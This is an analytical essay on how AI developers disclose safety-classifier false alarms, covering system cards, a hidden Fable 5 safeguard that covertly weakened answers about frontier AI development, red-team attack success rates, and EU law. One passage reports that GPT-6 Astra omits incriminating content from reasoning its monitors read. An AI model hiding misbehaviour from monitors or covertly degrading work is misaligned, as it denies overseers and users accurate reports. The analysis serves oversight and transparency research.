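The card identifies some problem inputs, but in places where few users would look. Anthropic gives no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. A programmer who has lost the source code of an old tool would want to know this before paying for Fable 5. ALICE, an outside tester, found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but the card includes no examples.

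The Fable 5.1 card covers false alarms more directly. Anthropic says it blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs because attackers use the technique more often than defenders do, and it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for such searches. It also charts how often the classifiers block defensive work, but doesn't state in the text or captions how many examples the charts are based on.

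To measure the blocking of defensive coding, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to label the purely defensive sessions. This labeling is another weakness, because if the labeling model and the classifier both misclassify the same harmless sessions as attacks, the chart leaves out those false alarms.

Anthropic gives much more detail about attacks. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from that model alone. Gray Swan, another testing company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 3% on similar harmful questions.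 Readers can calculate this limit only because the card gives the number of questions.

OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra mostly lists improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones, but the overview gives neither rate. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* is more specific about the limits on cybersecurity work, reporting that Astra can do secure code review but can't create exploits.

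OpenAI's overview gives only one sample size, for a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, as other tests OpenAI reports suggest. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. The monitors could therefore have missed more, which would lower the number of flags even if the behaviour stayed the same.

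Meta's card comes closest to stating a classifier's errors plainly. It defines the 14 categories and warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts that the model lacks. It also gives a false-alarm rate of 4% on English replies, measured on an internal test whose size Meta doesn't give. With an open model, outsiders can make up for such gaps by running their own tests, as Hu did.

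### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published the same day in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, quotes the original description of this safeguard. Unlike the other safeguards, it would make Fable 5's answers less effective without the user seeing any sign of it, instead of falling back to another model.

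The card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts the model by training a small number of weights. Anthropic says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and that the launched version caused no increase in signs of distress in the model.

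Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other AI developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and the safeguard would also affect people willing to ignore those terms. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

That estimate averages over everyone, which makes the safeguard's effect look negligible. If the affected organisations sent as much traffic as the average customer, the safeguard would have altered about 30% of their requests. Large AI developers probably send far more than the average, which would lower that share. But a small research group whose work was mostly about training models could have triggered the safeguard constantly.

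The company had therefore disclosed that the safeguard existed, but not when it acted. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the passage in a blog post. Its title, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), sums up the main objection.

Interconnects made a more detailed case. Its author accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible classifiers, even sensitive ones, for cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it didn't treat AI research the same way. He wrote that he could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own work building models. He also suspected that Anthropic was protecting its market position, since the safeguard hindered potential competitors.

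Anthropic had reversed the policy by 11 June. It told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, as Willison reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason.

In a longer statement on its developer account, Anthropic explained why it had originally hidden the safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the rest of the statement, in which Anthropic warned that the visible version would cause more false alarms until it had improved the classifiers.

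The dispute over whether Anthropic should block this work at all continued after the company made the blocking visible. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category. Interconnects credited Anthropic with acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust.

On the same day, Anthropic revised the system card and noted the change in its changelog. According to the new description, the classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The description omits the earlier 0.03% estimate, although Anthropic expected more false alarms from the new version of the classifiers. The original wording is still available mainly because critics quoted it.

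### Whether secrecy reduces false alarms

Anthropic's argument for secrecy is plausible. Each time users see a block, they learn that a particular wording failed, and a persistent user can work out from a series of blocks where the boundary lies. The developer can compensate with a wider safety margin, but that blocks more harmless requests.

But the harm done by each false alarm also matters. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 50 of a million requests, while a visible one with a wider margin affects 500. The hidden safeguard does less harm overall only if each of its errors is less than ten times as harmful as a visible one. Hidden errors can easily be worse than that. A researcher affected by a visible error gets an answer from an older model and knows it, while one affected by a hidden error may spend days looking for a fault in code that Fable 5 deliberately wrote badly, or may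 publish a wrong result.

Later evidence also suggests that visible safeguards don't need such wide margins permanently. Anthropic tests its cyber safeguards with an automated attacker that can see when a request has been blocked and can retry up to 400 times. The attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5 at launch and 57% against Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in an updated version of this test, and that its classifiers blocked defensive coding significantly less often.

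At least in cybersecurity, then, a developer can reduce false alarms from visible safeguards without a measurable loss of robustness. But Anthropic designed both tests itself, and neither covers requests about AI development. The improvement also took almost three months, which fits Anthropic's claim that the real advantage of secrecy was speed.

Secrecy may also work least well against the people it is meant to stop. A large AI developer can compare Fable 5's code with its own engineers' work and notice that something is wrong, while a student training a small model is more likely to assume the mistake is their own.

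### What users and outsiders gain from disclosure

Users can plan around a safeguard they know about. A company that analyses compiled programs can choose another model, and one that sees a fifth of its coding tasks fall back can decide whether Fable 5 is worth the higher price. Anthropic helped a little in its launch announcement by admitting that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes react to harmless requests, but that warning is too general to show which users would have trouble.

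Visible blocks also let users report errors. Anthropic asked people to report mistaken flags with a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps or an appeal form for API requests. Users could not have disputed the hidden safeguard's flags in these ways, because they have to know about a flag to dispute it. Anthropic therefore based its claim of "very few false positives" on its own measurements, and it gave no rate in its statement.

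Outsiders need the same information to check a developer's claims. The organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 at least knew that its safeguards had interfered, because the blocks were visible. With the hidden safeguard, an organisation testing Fable 5's ability to do AI research could have published a score that was too low, and readers wouldn't have known why.

Some users accept frequent blocks. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, argues that without strict safeguards the public would have had no access to Fable 5 and would have used Opus all the time, which is worse than an occasional fallback. This argument supports a wide margin at launch but not hiding it, since the user benefits from the fallback whether or not the margin is disclosed.

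### Public rates and private examples

As a compromise, developers could publish the categories they block and their error rates, while showing detailed examples only to auditors. Anthropic had done something close to this with the hidden safeguard. In the original card, it named the category, gave examples of the work covered and estimated how much traffic would be affected, but researchers still couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been weakened. The public part of any such arrangement therefore has to include a notice each time the safeguard acts.

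A second difficulty is that publishing what causes missed hazards is riskier than publishing what causes false alarms. The food company's entry on Latin names would do little harm if published. Someone with a hazardous request might learn to avoid those names, but the entry doesn't show that this would get the request past the classifier. If the company published the kind of harmless text that most often masks a threat, it would show people how to hide one. It could instead publish an overall miss rate for each hazard and show only auditors which kinds of input cause the misses.

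Even that would leave out some people who need the details. A bank that relies on a classifier to protect Burmese-speaking customers needs to know if the classifier misses most hazards in Burmese. The bank is neither an auditor nor part of the general public, so the developer would also need to tell business customers in confidence. Confidentiality achieves little for open guard models, because anyone can run them on Burmese text and publish the results.

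Tiered disclosure already works reasonably well for attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards before launch. Anthropic published the institute's finding that its testers got answers to single cyber questions within a few hours but did not reliably complete long attacks. Readers learned about the weakness without getting the technique. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them in June, and Anthropic says the center agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

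Both institutions were looking for missed hazards. An audit of false alarms would instead need a random sample of flagged and unflagged requests, labels from people who know the field, and permission to read users' conversations. Auditors could then publish a false-alarm rate for nurses, programmers or biologists without releasing any requests. Privacy would be a bigger obstacle than the risk of evasion, because most of the requests would come from people who had done nothing wrong.

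### The Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires intermediary services, which range from internet providers to social networks, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Providers that use automated tools must describe them, state their purposes, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small companies are generally exempt. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language, which could reveal differences between languages that an average hides.

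Article 15 doesn't define how to calculate these indicators, and the results depend on the method. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 8,000. It could report an error rate of 0.8%. If reviewers then checked a random sample of the removals and found that 5% were mistakes, the platform would have wrongly removed about 50,000 posts. Neither figure would include the hazards that the classifier missed. Overall accuracy would be no more useful when hazards are rare.

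Article 17 of the Act also requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they remove a post or make it less visible, and to mention any use of automated tools in the decision. So, with some exceptions, a social network may not secretly demote a user's posts. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 did something similar to a chatbot's answers.

It is less clear how far the Act applies to chatbots. It defines content moderation as action against material that users provide. Flagging a user's prompt might fit this definition, but weakening a reply might not, because the reply is the company's own output. A private conversation also differs from a post that a platform stores and shows to other people.

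### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the labeling requirements for laboratory tests. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For a classifier, an interferent such as a Latin name would be one of those circumstances. The instructions must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and their instructions to state the accuracy metrics.

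Most safety classifiers fall outside these articles because filtering a general chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Coverage depends on intended use, so a classifier meant to detect cheating during university exams, or to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, would normally be covered. A guard model could also be covered as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside approval.

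The information goes to the organisation that uses the system, not to the public. In the exam example, the university would receive the accuracy figures and the known problem inputs, but a student accused of cheating might not. The bank would need a similar confidential disclosure.

Developers of general-purpose models have other duties. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework deals with systemic risks, so it is more relevant to a classifier that misses a request for help with a weapon than to one that blocks a nurse's question.

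The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A university that buys an exam classifier before December 2027 will have to ask for its error rates and known problem inputs in the contract.
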